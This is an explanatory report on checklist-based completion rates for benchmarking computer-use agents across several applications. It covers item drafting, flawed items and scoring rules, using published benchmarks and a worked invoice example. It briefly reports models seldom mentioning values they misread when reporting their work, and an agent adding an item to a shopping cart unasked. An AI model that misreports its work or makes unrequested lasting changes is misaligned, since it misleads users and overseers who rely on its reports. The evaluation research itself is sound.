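# Checklist Completion Rates for Evaluating Computer-Use Agents on Multi-Application Tasks

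## What a completion rate measures and where the idea came from

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating software on a computer or phone, through the screen, the command line or both. A user types a request in plain language, such as a request to email a colleague some possible meeting dates, and the agent opens the programs, fills in the fields and presses the buttons. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The simplest method is pass or fail, where an agent passes only if it completes the whole task. A checklist completion rate is a more detailed score, for which the evaluator splits each task into small conditions, checks each one separately, and reports the fraction that the agent met.

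Much of the interest in completion rates comes from multi-application tasks. These tasks need two or more programs or services, and the agent usually has to carry information from one to another. A simple example is copying a total from a PDF into a spreadsheet and then emailing the spreadsheet.

### How a test run works

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes computer use as a loop. The computer's state includes every running program. The agent sees only part of that state through an observation, such as a screenshot of the window in front. It uses the observation and the instruction to pick an action, which can be a mouse click, a key press or a higher-level command. The action changes the state, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop continues until the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reaches a step limit. The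 record of observations and actions is called the trajectory.

The difference between the computer's state and what the screen shows matters for scoring. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) points out that a saved document and an unsaved one can look the same on screen except for one character in the title bar. Evaluators often have to open the file to check whether the agent saved it, because the screenshots are not enough to tell.

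A benchmark adds a preparation stage before the loop and a check after it. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Apple's macOS, uses a fairly typical procedure. Its software starts a fresh virtual machine, which takes up to 30 seconds. A setup script then creates the starting state by placing files, launching applications or filling a database. The agent receives the instruction and works alone until it signals that it has finished or reaches 50 steps. An evaluation script inspects the final state of the machine, and the software then destroys the machine so that nothing carries over to the next task.

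This final-state check covers the state of files, applications and services when the agent stops, regardless of how the agent did the task. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with a Python script gets the same credit as one that clicks through the menus.

### The formula

For a single task, the calculation is a division:

completion rate = items completed / total items

A completion item is one small condition that is either met or not met. Fu and colleagues call it a checkpoint. A task's checklist is its full set of items. In their example, the task "create a calendar and add three events" has four items, one for the calendar and one for each event. An agent that meets three of these items scores 0.75. The same run scores 0 under pass/fail scoring, because Fu and colleagues count a task as passed only when every item is met.

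A benchmark's overall completion rate is usually the average of its task scores. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of task *t* as P_t = (1/n_t) × Σ c_{t,i}, where n_t is the number of checklist items and c_{t,i} is 1 if item *i* holds and 0 otherwise. It then averages P_t over tasks, so a task with three items counts as much as a task with twelve. The companion figure, the end-to-end success rate, is the share of tasks that count as wholly successful, though benchmarks define "wholly" differently.

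A score of 0.75 means that the agent completed three quarters of the checklist items. That may not be three quarters of the work, since one item may take two clicks and another may take twenty. The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the task into items. If the calendar checklist had only two items, one for the calendar and one for "all three events are present", an agent that created the calendar and two of the events would score 0.5 instead of 0.75 for the same result.

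### Why one pass or fail says little about a long task

In one long multi-application task from XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the agent has to file an expense claim. It follows a tutorial in a PDF, operates an old reimbursement portal, finds the right amount in a set of messy receipts, and traces the order through an email account and a bank account. A new email arrives midway and changes what the claim should contain. Some employee details are only in an earlier report, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. It then has to review the claim and submit it.

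An agent can fail at many points in this task, and pass/fail scoring gives zero for all of them. An agent that never opens the portal scores the same as one that prepares the whole claim correctly but skips the last check. OSWorld 2.0 gives this as its reason for moving to partial credit. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that when most models fail to reach the final goal, the success rate cannot separate those that nearly got there from those that failed at the first step.

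Success rates fall quickly as tasks gain more items, even if the completion rate stays the same. An agent that meets each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, would finish about 81% of four-item tasks (0.95⁴) but only about 25% of tasks with 27 items, which is roughly the average in OSWorld 2.0. Its completion rate would be 95% on both. An agent that meets each item 80% of the time would finish a 27-item task about once in 400 attempts. On a hundred such tasks it would most likely score zero, as would an agent that meets half the items. Real items are not independent, because one misread receipt can cause an agent to fail several at once, so the actual drop is usually gentler. Success rates still fall as items are added, however, so a rate near zero gives little information about how many items an agent meets.

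Another argument for checklists is that they help diagnose failures. Dong (2026) notes in *OSWorld-Pro* that an agent that makes typing mistakes needs a different remedy from one that clicks in the wrong place, and that checking only the final result does not distinguish the two. OSWorld-Pro therefore divides a little over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 sub-goals. In a multi-application task, items tied to particular programs can show roughly where the agent failed, for example when the spreadsheet is right but the email went out with the wrong attachment.

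The argument for pass/fail scoring is that it is closer to what a user wants. Someone who asks an agent to file an expense claim gets little from a claim that is 90% done but never reaches the finance department. Sager and colleagues argue that a standard measure of task success should become the norm for comparing agents. The checklist method is compatible with this, since an evaluator who has checked every item can report both full and partial completion. The 2026 benchmarks in the table below include some measure of each.

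### From pass/fail to partial credit

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) is the best-known pass/fail benchmark for desktop agents. It has 369 tasks in real applications, each with its own starting state and evaluation script. People completed about 72% of them and the best model about 12%. Pillai and colleagues count 101 tasks that involve more than one application.

Partial credit would not have added much at that point, because the tasks are short. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld task by task, reports that most tasks need fewer than ten actions. The median task, such as filling the background of an image with green, takes six, and about 12% need more than 20.

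Partial credit developed in neighbouring fields around the same time. AgentBoard (2024), which tests language-model agents in text games, simulated households, websites and tool use, introduced a "progress rate", which records the furthest the agent got toward the goal at any point in the run. Depending on the task, progress is either how closely the state matches the goal or the share of labelled sub-goals reached. In WebCanvas (2024), which uses live websites, annotators marked "key nodes", steps that any successful route has to pass through, and agents earned credit for each one they reached. CRAB (2024) arranged sub-goals in a graph.

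Work on smartphone agents used the term "completion rate" itself. *Mobile-Agent-RAG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a completion rate alongside a success rate and treats both as standard measures taken from the earlier systems Mobile-Agent-v2 (2024) and Mobile-Agent-E (2025). Those two systems target phone tasks with many steps, where an agent can complete many steps correctly and still fail the task.

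Partial credit spread slowly among agent benchmarks. Fu and colleagues compared MacAgentBench with 20 others and found checkpoints in only three: TheAgentCompany (2024), PinchBench (2025) and Claw-Eval (2026). They report that none of the three relies on fixed rules for checking.

### Short desktop tasks are now largely solved

Agents then became good at the short tasks. In July 2025 the OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. By July 2026, according to Pillai and colleagues, leading agents exceeded 85% on it, above the original human result of 72%. In August 赵 (2026) reported in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, a news report from Hangzhou, that an agent from a Zhejiang company led the OSWorld ranking with 90.2%.

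That may be close to the most the benchmark can measure. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, such as a wrong reference answer or an unclear instruction. Some of those errors make a check too lenient, so an agent can score above 90%, but differences between agents above that level are hard to interpret.

A newer test supports the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the top models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The company had planned to publish a benchmark but published its findings instead, because it could not find a fair way to make the tasks hard enough to separate the best models by how well they use a browser. Most of the remaining errors are values that a model misread from the screen, and the model seldom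 mentions them in its report of the work.

Evaluation has shifted to longer tasks. The median task takes a person about two minutes in OSWorld and about 1.6 hours in OSWorld 2.0. When OSWorld 2.0 was released in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of its tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. Those scores are already dated, and the partial score has since become a headline number. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists 89.3% for the model on a set from OSWorld 2.1 and labels it "partial".

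### Five benchmarks with completion items

Most of the evidence on how completion rates behave comes from five benchmarks published between November 2025 and August 2026.

| Benchmark | Date | Platform | Tasks | Multi-application share | Items per task | Who or what checks the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Eval-RAG, from Zhou and colleagues | Nov 2025 | Android phones | 50 | All (2–3 apps each) | No average in the main text | Not stated in the main text |
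| WindowsWorld, from Li and colleagues | Apr 2026 | Windows | 181 | 77.9% | 4.97 | Model judge |
| MacAgentBench, from Fu and colleagues | June 2026 | macOS | 676 | 20.7% (140 tasks) | 4.1, multi-application tasks only | Programs |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | June 2026 | Linux desktop and 31 self-hosted websites | 108 | 64.8% | 27.25 | Mostly programs; model judges decide 11.53% of the score |
| DuMateBench, from Niu and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Files and tools in Linux containers | 200 | No direct figure; 79.5% span two or more capability areas | 6.29 | Programs, plus a separate rubric for a model judge |

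Mobile-Eval-RAG, the test set from the Mobile-Agent-RAG paper, is the only one of the five that runs on phones. Its tasks cover information search, trending topics, restaurants, shopping and travel, and take 16.9 steps on average. Zhou and colleagues built it to test an agent that looks up worked examples before it plans. Those examples come from the same dataset as the tasks, so the agent's scores may not carry over well to other phone tasks.

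In WindowsWorld, a language model wrote tasks based on 16 occupations, such as accountant and software engineer, and people then reviewed them. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent recognises this. The checklist items describe intermediate states, such as the target file being open, so the judge needs the trajectory as well as the final state. A separate judgement covers the final state.

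MacAgentBench has the most tasks of the five, but only its 140 multi-application tasks have checklists, each with two to seven items. Fu and colleagues made four variants of every original task by changing names, dates and wording, so the 140 come from 35 originals.

OSWorld 2.0 has by far the longest checklists. It hosts its own copies of services such as email, banking and team chat, so it can control the starting state and read the final state directly. In some tasks the agent can ask questions of a simulated user, who knows only what the task designer has specified.

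DuMateBench differs from the other benchmarks in the table. Niu and colleagues rebuilt its tasks from real user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform, and deliberately worsened the working conditions with missing software, network failures and distracting files. The agents work mostly on files and with tools inside a container rather than clicking through a desktop. The 79.5% in the table counts tasks that combine areas such as coding, web search and document editing. It is not comparable with the other figures in its column, because a task can combine two of those areas without involving two applications in the usual sense.

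## Writing the checklist items

As the calendar example showed, the way an evaluator divides a task into items changes the score. Several benchmark teams have published their drafting procedures, some with whole checklists, so outsiders can see the teams' choices and the flaws in the lists.

An example invented for this report illustrates the procedure. A user records supplier invoices in a workbook called Invoices_March.xlsx, which already has twelve rows. Three new invoices have arrived by email, for 420.00, 185.50 and 96.25, a total of 701.75. The user tells the agent, "Add the three invoices in my inbox to the workbook, save the sheet as a PDF in Reports, and email the PDF to Dana with the total."

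### From an instruction to a checklist

The checklist writer first lists the outcomes that the instruction requires: an updated workbook, a PDF in the Reports folder and an email to Dana. Opening the mail program is not an outcome, because the user would not mind if the agent got the invoices some other way. The user also expects the twelve older rows to stay as they were, although the instruction doesn't say so. A preservation item covers this by checking that the agent left alone something it had no reason to change.

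The author then splits each outcome until every part has one yes-or-no answer. "The workbook is up to date" has no clear answer if the agent entered two invoices correctly and mistyped the third, so each invoice gets its own item. The email needs two items, because an agent can attach the right file and still state the wrong total.

Each item also needs a place to look for evidence and a description of what should be there. For an invoice row, the place is the saved workbook, and the row should show the right supplier, invoice number, date and amount. For the email, it is the mail server's record of sent messages, since a draft does not show that the agent sent anything. An item such as "the agent read the invoices carefully" has no such evidence, so the author drops it.

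Next, the author removes any requirement about how the agent does the task. An agent may type the rows, paste them or write them with a script, and it may make the PDF through a print dialog or an export menu. Checks that accept only the expected solution are a known source of error in pass/fail benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In the OSWorld part of the sample, the evaluation scripts had rejected a valid alternative solution in 8 of 57 runs (14.0%). The sample is small, and these were verdicts on whole tasks. In a checklist, the same mistake wrongly fails one item instead of the whole task, but there are more checks where it can occur.

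People then review the list, and *OSWORLD 2.0* has the most thorough review of the benchmarks discussed here. Two annotators independently carry out the whole task and check that the environment contains everything an agent needs, that the items capture the intended outcome, and that the items cover the main workflow with balanced weights. Reviewers must also confirm that each item marks meaningful progress and not a "shallow" intermediate state.

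Carrying out the task can reveal faults that are hard to notice when reading it. Dong and colleagues found an OSWorld task about the battery percentage that no agent could complete, because the virtual machine had no battery data. In the invoice task, one reviewer might total the three new invoices and another the whole sheet. The author should fix this in the instruction, which now ends "with the total of the three", rather than pick one reading in the checklist and penalise agents that pick the other. The OSWorld 2.0 team similarly tightens the instruction or removes the task if it cannot list the acceptable outputs. If it can list them, it loosens the check so that harmless formatting differences pass.

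The finished checklist for the invoice task has eight items.

| No. | Item | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The row for the invoice is correct (one item per invoice) | The saved workbook |
| 4 | The older rows are unchanged | The saved workbook, compared with a copy from before the run |
| 5 | The PDF exists in Reports | The contents of the folder |
| 6 | The PDF shows the three correct rows | The text of the PDF |
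| 7 | An email with the PDF went to Dana | The mail server's record of sent messages |
| 8 | The email states the correct total | The text of that message |

### Three documented recipes

Zhou and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-pro to draft the checklists for their phone benchmark, Mobile-Eval-RAG, prompting it for objective and critical points of progress. Human annotators then revised the drafts for clarity, accuracy and coverage. Tasks with two applications have eight items, tasks with three have ten, and all items carry equal weight.

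In one of their tasks, the agent has to search in Chrome for electric cars under $35,000 and write down three options and their main features in Notes. The task's eight checklist items are below, with a comment on each.

| Item | Comment |
|---|---|
| Opened Chrome | A step on the way |
| Searched for "electric cars under $35k" | A step on the way |
| Checked top 3 results | A step; the user did not say where to look |
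| Compared specs of at least 3 models | A step; the user did not ask for a comparison |
| Verified prices are under $35k | The user's condition, worded as something the agent does |
| Opened Notes | A step on the way |
| Created a new note | A step, though the user does need a note |
| Wrote key features of 3 models | The result the user asked for |

Only the last item is clearly about what the user receives. An agent that opens both applications, runs the search and creates an empty note meets four of the eight items and scores 0.5. The price limit is also awkwardly placed, because its item covers whether the agent checked the prices, not whether the cars in the note are within the limit.

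Items like these can be useful. Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure progress through long phone tasks, and their human annotators could see each step because they watched the runs live. If most agents get lost early, "Opened Notes" separates those that reached the second application from those that did not. But the resulting percentage looks like a share of the work done, even though half of it can come from steps that produce nothing the user can use.

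WindowsWorld (Li et al.) aims for checklist items that do not depend on the agent's exact actions. A model writes each task together with its intermediate checks. Its prompt calls for every mandatory step to be written as an observable state. The prompt also specifies two to four checks for tasks in a single application, three to six for simple sequences across applications, and four to eight for tasks with conditions or calculations. A second model pass removes action wording such as "click button X" and keeps states such as "the target file is open". People then verify that each remaining item is essential to any valid route, and reject tasks whose criteria rest on subjective judgement.

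Wording an item as a state, such as "the target file is open", solves part of the problem, because the agent can open the file from a menu, with a keyboard shortcut or by double-clicking it. But the item still describes an intermediate step, and an agent that edits the file from the command line may never open it in a window.

The WindowsWorld prompt also forbids specific values that are not in the instruction, so a check should read "average calculated" and not "average is 85000". This stops the model from making up numbers, but it also means a wrong average can pass the check. The prompt has this rule because the WindowsWorld pipeline generates the spreadsheets and documents after people have approved the tasks, so nobody knows the right average when the model writes the check. In the invoice task, the three amounts were set before the checklist was written, so item 8 can require 701.75.

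*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, provides the third recipe. It describes RealMobile, a benchmark of 100 tasks on physical phones running live Chinese applications. Experts design the tasks, and the team collects both successful and failed runs. A model then drafts the checklist items, which the team calls sub-goals, and a set of veto conditions, and experts revise both. Most tasks have three to six sub-goals, a number the team chose to balance precision against the cost of annotation. Veto conditions are errors serious enough to void the whole run, such as sending a message to the wrong contact.

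RealMobile's most useful idea is to accept more than one ending to a task. One task asks the agent to like, favourite and "coin" a creator's latest video on the video site Bilibili, where coins are a kind of tip that users give from a limited balance. If the account has coins, the agent must give one to pass the last checklist item. If it has none, the agent earns the same credit when the page shows that the coining did not happen. This way, the agent does not lose points because of a balance it does not control.

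The recipe does not remove every fault. In another RealMobile task, the agent must find three songs in a rainy-day playlist on the social network Xiaohongshu and add them to Favorites in the QQ Music app. The second of the four checklist items is "Open QQ Music", which is worth a quarter of the score. The other three are finding the playlist, searching for three songs in QQ Music, and searching for the right ones. No item requires adding the songs to Favorites. There is a veto for adding the wrong songs, but an agent that searches for the right songs and adds none could apparently score 1.0.

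In all three recipes, a model writes the first draft and people correct it. OSWorld 2.0 relied much more on people. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the final benchmark, writing both the tasks and the evaluation code. OSWorld 2.0 also tried model-written task proposals, but many did not allow for alternative valid solutions. Model drafting is much cheaper, and the published lists suggest that quality depends heavily on how closely the human reviewers compare each item with the instruction.

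### How many items, and how fine

Most RealMobile tasks have three to six items, while OSWorld 2.0 tasks have an average of 27.25. Much of this difference comes from task length. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours, so there is very roughly one item for every three or four minutes of work. WindowsWorld's simple multi-application tasks need at least 18 actions on average and have three to six items, or one for every three to six actions. The shorter tasks in Mobile-Eval-RAG take about 14 steps, and nearly all of them have eight items. That is more than one item for every two steps, which helps explain why so many items describe individual steps.

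Zhou and colleagues use a standard structure partly so that tasks can be compared fairly. With a fixed count, each item is worth 12.5 percentage points in every two-application task, so readers can easily tell what a score of 0.75 means. The fixed count also stops a drafting model from writing five items for one task and fifteen for a similar one.

The number of applications is a poor guide to the amount of work in a task. One task in Mobile-Eval-RAG asks for the address and average rating of a hotpot restaurant. Another asks for a route to four museums in Washington, D.C., with notes on entry fees and opening hours. Both use two applications, so both get eight checklist items. The restaurant task requires only two facts, but the museum task requires at least eight plus the route, so some of its items must combine several facts.

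Short tasks have the opposite problem, because the author may have to pad the list. A three-application task about promising technology startups has "Mentioned industries" as one of its ten items, although industries are not mentioned in the instruction. The fixed count may or may not be the reason for this item, but a quota encourages such additions. Averaging over tasks already keeps long checklists from dominating a benchmark's overall score, so a fixed count isn't needed for that purpose.

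A range, as in WindowsWorld and RealMobile, is probably better. Within that range, it is reasonable to split an item when an agent could plausibly get one part right and the other wrong, and the user would care about the difference. The three invoice rows meet both conditions. If one item covered all three, an agent that entered two invoices correctly would get the same credit as an agent that entered none.

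The rule can also produce too many items. Each row has a supplier, an invoice number, a date and an amount, and an agent could get any one of them wrong. With a separate item for each field, the rows would have twelve items instead of three, and the whole checklist would have seventeen. The two email items would then make up about 12% of the score instead of 25%, though the email matters as much as before. For most purposes it is better to keep one item per row and have the checker record which field was wrong, which preserves the diagnostic detail without changing how much each part of the task counts.

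### Items that distort the score

The best catalogue of badly written items comes from a paper on model judges, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It describes the Universal Verifier, a system built mainly at Microsoft that judges whether an agent completed a web task. The verifier writes a rubric for each task, a checklist whose items can be worth several points, and scores the run against it. Over 32 experiments, the team raised the system's agreement with human verdicts from near zero to about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement.

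Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of that gain to better rubric design alone. They call this estimate anecdotal, and the exact share is uncertain because it comes from a record of successive experiments rather than a test that removed one change at a time. It still suggests that the wording of the items deserves about as much attention as all the later steps combined.

The most common fault in their examples is an invented requirement, which they call a phantom criterion. One task asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric gave one point each for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had asked for. The agent earned 5 points out of 9, and the system recorded a failure. The improved rubric dropped those three items, so the same 5 points were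 out of 6 and counted as a success.

Invented requirements often describe things a helpful assistant might do. Another of the old rubrics gave two points for the start date, syllabus and enrolment details of an online course, when the user had only asked for the latest free Stanford course on computer vision. An item belongs on the checklist only if the user could fairly call the task unfinished without it. The preservation item in the invoice task passes this test even though the instruction never mentions the older rows, because a user who found them damaged would complain.

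Human reviewers do not catch every invented requirement. In one WindowsWorld task, the agent must crop the image logo_raw.png to a square and email the result. Two of the four intermediate checks require the file name "logo_cropped.png", which does not appear in the instruction. An agent that saves the image as "logo_square.png" does what the user asked but could lose half of the intermediate score. The drafting prompt forbids invented requirements, yet these checks passed review by both the second model and the human reviewers.

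The same checklist has a less obvious fault: one item tests something close to the request, but not the request itself. The instruction is to crop the image, while the check is whether the photo "is resized to square", so an agent could pass by squashing a wide logo into a square. Rosset and colleagues give the example of confusing the number of people who work remotely with the number of remote job postings. In an example from OSWorld 2.0, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the check covers only the waypoints, a driving route can earn the credit.

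Sometimes a checklist omits a requirement. One task from Zhou and colleagues asks for three dishes and their prices from a Chinese restaurant in Chicago, but the final item on its checklist requires a summary of why people like the restaurant. An agent that writes down exactly what the user wanted fails that item, while an agent that writes the summary and leaves out the dishes can score 100%. A reviewer can catch such errors by checking that every requirement in the instruction has a checklist item and that every item matches a requirement.

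Overlapping items count the same thing more than once. A rubric might require the agent to identify the right neighbourhood and then to search for hotels there, so one wrong name loses points on both items. Rosset and colleagues handle this by judging each item on whether the agent acted reasonably given what it knew at that point. This suits a score for the agent's conduct but works less well for a final-state check, because a hotel in the wrong part of town is no use to the user however sensibly the agent searched for it. Checklist writers can at least remove items that require the same evidence in different words.

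Conditional items apply only in some circumstances. A user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. If the rubric has an item for each, no agent can properly meet both. The Universal Verifier marks such items as conditional and determines after the run which ones count. In one of its examples, a user asks how much it costs to choose a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, and asks to be told if there are no such flights. The item for reporting the price is worth 4 of the 13 points and counts only if direct flights exist. There were direct flights, and the agent earned 10 out of 13. If there had been none, the maximum would have been 9.

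RealMobile's alternative endings deal with the same problem and keep the number of items constant. Repeated runs are easier to compare because a change on a live website does not change the denominator, but the checklist writer has to think of the alternatives in advance. If a benchmark controls its own starting state, it is often simpler to decide whether the flight exists and write the item accordingly.

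Checklist items can also be flawed when they are written with the agent's run in view. In early versions of the Universal Verifier, one call to a language model wrote the rubric and scored the run. The model tended to write lenient items that the agent had already met, or items that described what the agent had done instead of what the user wanted. The team separated the two stages, so the model now writes the rubric from the task alone. The wording still varies, however. With identical prompts, kappa for the final verdict ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, which the team attributes largely to randomness in how the model writes rubrics. A benchmark that compares agents should therefore fix one reviewed checklist per task and use it for every run.

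Authors can still use runs while they develop a checklist. The OSWorld 2.0 team has several agents attempt each task and uses their runs to find gaps in the scoring and solutions that the annotators had not expected. These runs help to correct a list that will apply to all agents, whereas the early Universal Verifier fitted each list to the one run it was about to score.

Unwanted side effects are a reasonable exception. A fixed checklist can only catch damage that its author anticipated, such as changes to the older rows in the invoice workbook. In one run, a user asked for a comparison of shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. Few checklist authors would think to write an item for that. Rosset and colleagues let their system add a penalty after the run when it finds a lasting change that the user did not request.

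### Repairing a bad first draft

A first draft of the invoice checklist, also a constructed example, has many of these faults. It has eight items, like the final version, so the two differ only in what the items require.

| First draft | Fault | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A. The mail program is open and the attachments are in Downloads | Prescribes a route | Removed |
| B. The three invoices are in the workbook | Combines three answers and accepts wrong values | Split into items 1–3, each with the correct values |
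| C. The agent made the PDF with the Export menu | Prescribes a route | Removed; item 5 looks only for the PDF |
| D. Reports contains Invoices_March.pdf | Requires a file name that the user never gave | Item 5 accepts any name |
| E. An email to Dana is ready, with the PDF attached | Accepts a message that the agent never sent | Item 7 requires a sent message |
| F. The email states the total | Accepts any figure | Item 8 requires 701.75 |
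| G. The text of the message includes a combined amount | Repeats F | Removed |
| H. If an invoice is missing, the agent tells the user | All three invoices are in the inbox, so this never applies | Removed |

The draft also doesn't check that the older rows are intact, so the author adds item 4. Nor does it check the contents of the PDF, so an agent could export the sheet before adding the invoices and lose no credit. Item 6 covers this case.

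Two hypothetical runs show how much the changes affect the score. In the first, the agent does everything the user asked. It downloads the attachments, enters the rows correctly, makes the PDF through the print dialog, names it "Supplier invoices.pdf" and sends it to Dana with the right total. Under the first draft of the checklist, it fails items C and D, and H counts as unmet because the situation it covers never came up, so the score is 5 out of 8, or about 0.63.

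The second agent mistypes one amount and overwrites an older row. It exports the PDF from the Export menu, where the default name is Invoices_March.pdf, and leaves an unsent message with the PDF attached and the wrong total in the text. On the first draft of the checklist, it fails only item H and scores 7 out of 8, or about 0.88, well above the agent that did the job properly. On the final checklist, the first agent scores 1.0. The second gets credit for two correct rows and for a PDF in the right folder, so it scores 3 out of 8, or about 0.38.

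## Turning checked items into a score: order, dependence and weights

Checking every item gives an evaluator a list of yes/no verdicts, which most benchmarks reduce to one number. The score can depend heavily on the rule they use. Suppose an agent on the invoice task types the third amount as 69.25 instead of 96.25 but otherwise does what the user asked. It saves the workbook, exports the PDF to Reports and emails it to Dana with a total of 674.75 instead of 701.75. Items 3, 6 and 8 fail because the error appears in the workbook, the PDF and the total. The other five items pass.

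The table shows this run's score under seven rules. Some rules group the items into three stages: the workbook (items 1–4), the PDF (5–6) and the email (7–8).

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | At least one item failed | 0% |
| Fully completed stages | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Credit up to the first failure | 2/8 | 25% |
| Half credit for an unfinished task | 0.5 × 5/8 | 31.25% |
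| Average over the three stages | (3/4 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 | 58.3% |
| Plain fraction | 5/8 | 62.5% |
| No penalty for knock-on errors | 7/8 | 87.5% |

### A list or a single number

The list shows what went wrong better than a single score does. An agent can pass five of eight items in 56 ways, and runs with the same score can be very different. An agent that enters all three invoices correctly, overwrites an older row and never emails Dana also scores 62.5%. But anyone comparing several agents on a hundred tasks needs a summary, so benchmarks publish a score.

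The strictest scoring method gives no credit for partial work. *AutomationBench* (2026), which covers business tasks such as sending an email and updating sales leads, checks the end state of every connected application and gives credit only if the task is complete. It also tracks how close each model came, but does not include that figure in the score.

A pass threshold is more lenient than requiring every item. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 10 and counts 60% or more as a pass. Under that rule, the invoice run passes when scored by the plain fraction, even though Dana has the wrong total, but narrowly fails when scored by the average over stages. A pass rate based on a threshold is not comparable with one that requires every item, though both usually have the same name.

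### Whether the order of items counts

*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 120 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop and an Android phone emulator, 18 of which need both devices. It arranges the items of each task in a directed graph. Each item is a node, and an arrow from A to B means the evaluator checks B only after A has passed. Nodes with no incoming arrows are active from the start. After each agent action, the evaluator checks the active nodes and then activates any node whose prerequisites are complete. The score is C/N, the number of completed nodes divided by the number of nodes in the graph.

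The graph is a compromise between two older methods. Comparing the agent's actions with a model sequence gives detailed scores but penalises valid alternative routes, while checking only the final goal allows any route but gives no partial credit. A graph gives partial credit and allows the agent to complete independent branches in any order. The completion ratio also separated two systems with the same success rate. A single GPT-4o agent and a GPT-4o system with one sub-agent per device both completed 14.17% of the tasks, but their completion ratios were 38.01% and 33.34%.

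The score depends on which items the checklist's author makes prerequisites for others. Xu and colleagues treat one subtask as a prerequisite of another if its output is the other's input. In the invoice task, the PDF takes the finished workbook as its input and the email takes the PDF. If the PDF items become active only when all three rows are correct, the mistyped amount blocks everything after the workbook, and the run earns credit only for items 1, 2 and 4, or 37.5%. If the author instead adds a prerequisite only where an item is impossible without it (the PDF can't be emailed unless it exists), the run keeps its 62.5%. Making each item a prerequisite for the next gives 25%. It is probably best to add prerequisites only where the later item would be impossible without them, because adding them where one item just usually follows another denies the agent credit for work it did.

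*OSWORLD 2.0* has no such graph. Its evaluators score the final state against all items in no fixed order, so different valid routes can earn the same credit. This suits tasks that leave lasting results, such as files, records and sent messages. It also suits tasks that change partway through, such as the expense claim, where an entry that was correct twenty minutes in may be wrong by the end.

Checks during the run are more useful when the evidence disappears before the end. For example, an agent that looks up a route on a phone and then closes the map may leave nothing for a final check to find. But a condition that passes early can become false later. CRAB appears to let a node keep its credit once it has passed. Under that rule, "the older rows are unchanged" would pass after the agent's first click and stay passed even if the agent later overwrote a row. Items that require something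 to stay unchanged should therefore be checked in the final state, whatever rule the other items follow.

Whether to check items throughout a run and whether to enforce their order are separate choices. In WindowsWorld, Li and colleagues judge each item against the whole trajectory, so a file that was open only briefly can still count, but the score is a plain average of the verdicts with no prerequisites. If order matters to the user, as when an agent should back up a folder before deleting it, the checklist writer can add an item for it and use file timestamps as evidence.

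Some benchmarks also measure how direct the agent's route was. *KGCE* (Liu, Liu and Zhao, 2026) applies CRAB's graph and completion ratio to 104 educational tasks on Windows and Android, and adds measures such as a backtracking ratio, the number of steps spent going back after errors divided by all operations. Such measures are best reported separately from the completion rate, because they can favor an agent that completes less of the task. For example, CRAB's "execution efficiency" divides the completion ratio by the number of actions. An agent that completes one node out of four in a single action scores 0.25, while an agent that completes all four in eight actions scores 0.125.

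### When one mistake fails several items

One mistyped amount caused three items to fail, whereas never emailing Dana would cause two to fail. A single error can also account for many failures in real benchmarks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 browser tasks that end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet, failed 124 checks on the structure of the finished file, but 84 of those failures came from a single seed task in which it had made a deck without the requested slide structure. A reader who saw only the total would think that Comet has trouble with structure across all the tasks.

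The Universal Verifier does not count an early error against later items, as with the hotel search in the wrong neighbourhood. In another example from Rosset and colleagues, a user asked for the members of Nsync and Backstreet Boys, and then for the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent picked Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. The agent lost credit for choosing the wrong person but kept the credit for finding and reporting Timberlake's net worth.

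The argument for the rule is that the score then counts mistakes rather than their consequences. Two agents that each make one error lose a similar number of points, whether the error comes early or late in the task. This helps with diagnosis and training, because a developer can see that the agent can look up a net worth but can't reliably compare the lengths of names. The rule also stops the penalty for an error from depending on how many later items the checklist's author happened to write. Without the rule, the typing error in the invoice task fails three items, but it would have failed only two if the author had left out item 6.

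The argument against is that the user is left with a wrong result. The person who asked about the bands got the wrong man's net worth. Dana got an email with the wrong total, which may be worse than no email, since she would probably notice a missing email but has no reason to doubt the figure. A score of 87.5% for that run is hard to defend as a measure of work delivered.

The rule is also harder to apply consistently, because people disagree more about what was reasonable at each step than about whether the goal was met. In the Universal Verifier study, pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 on the outcome but 0.36 to 0.45 on the quality of the process.

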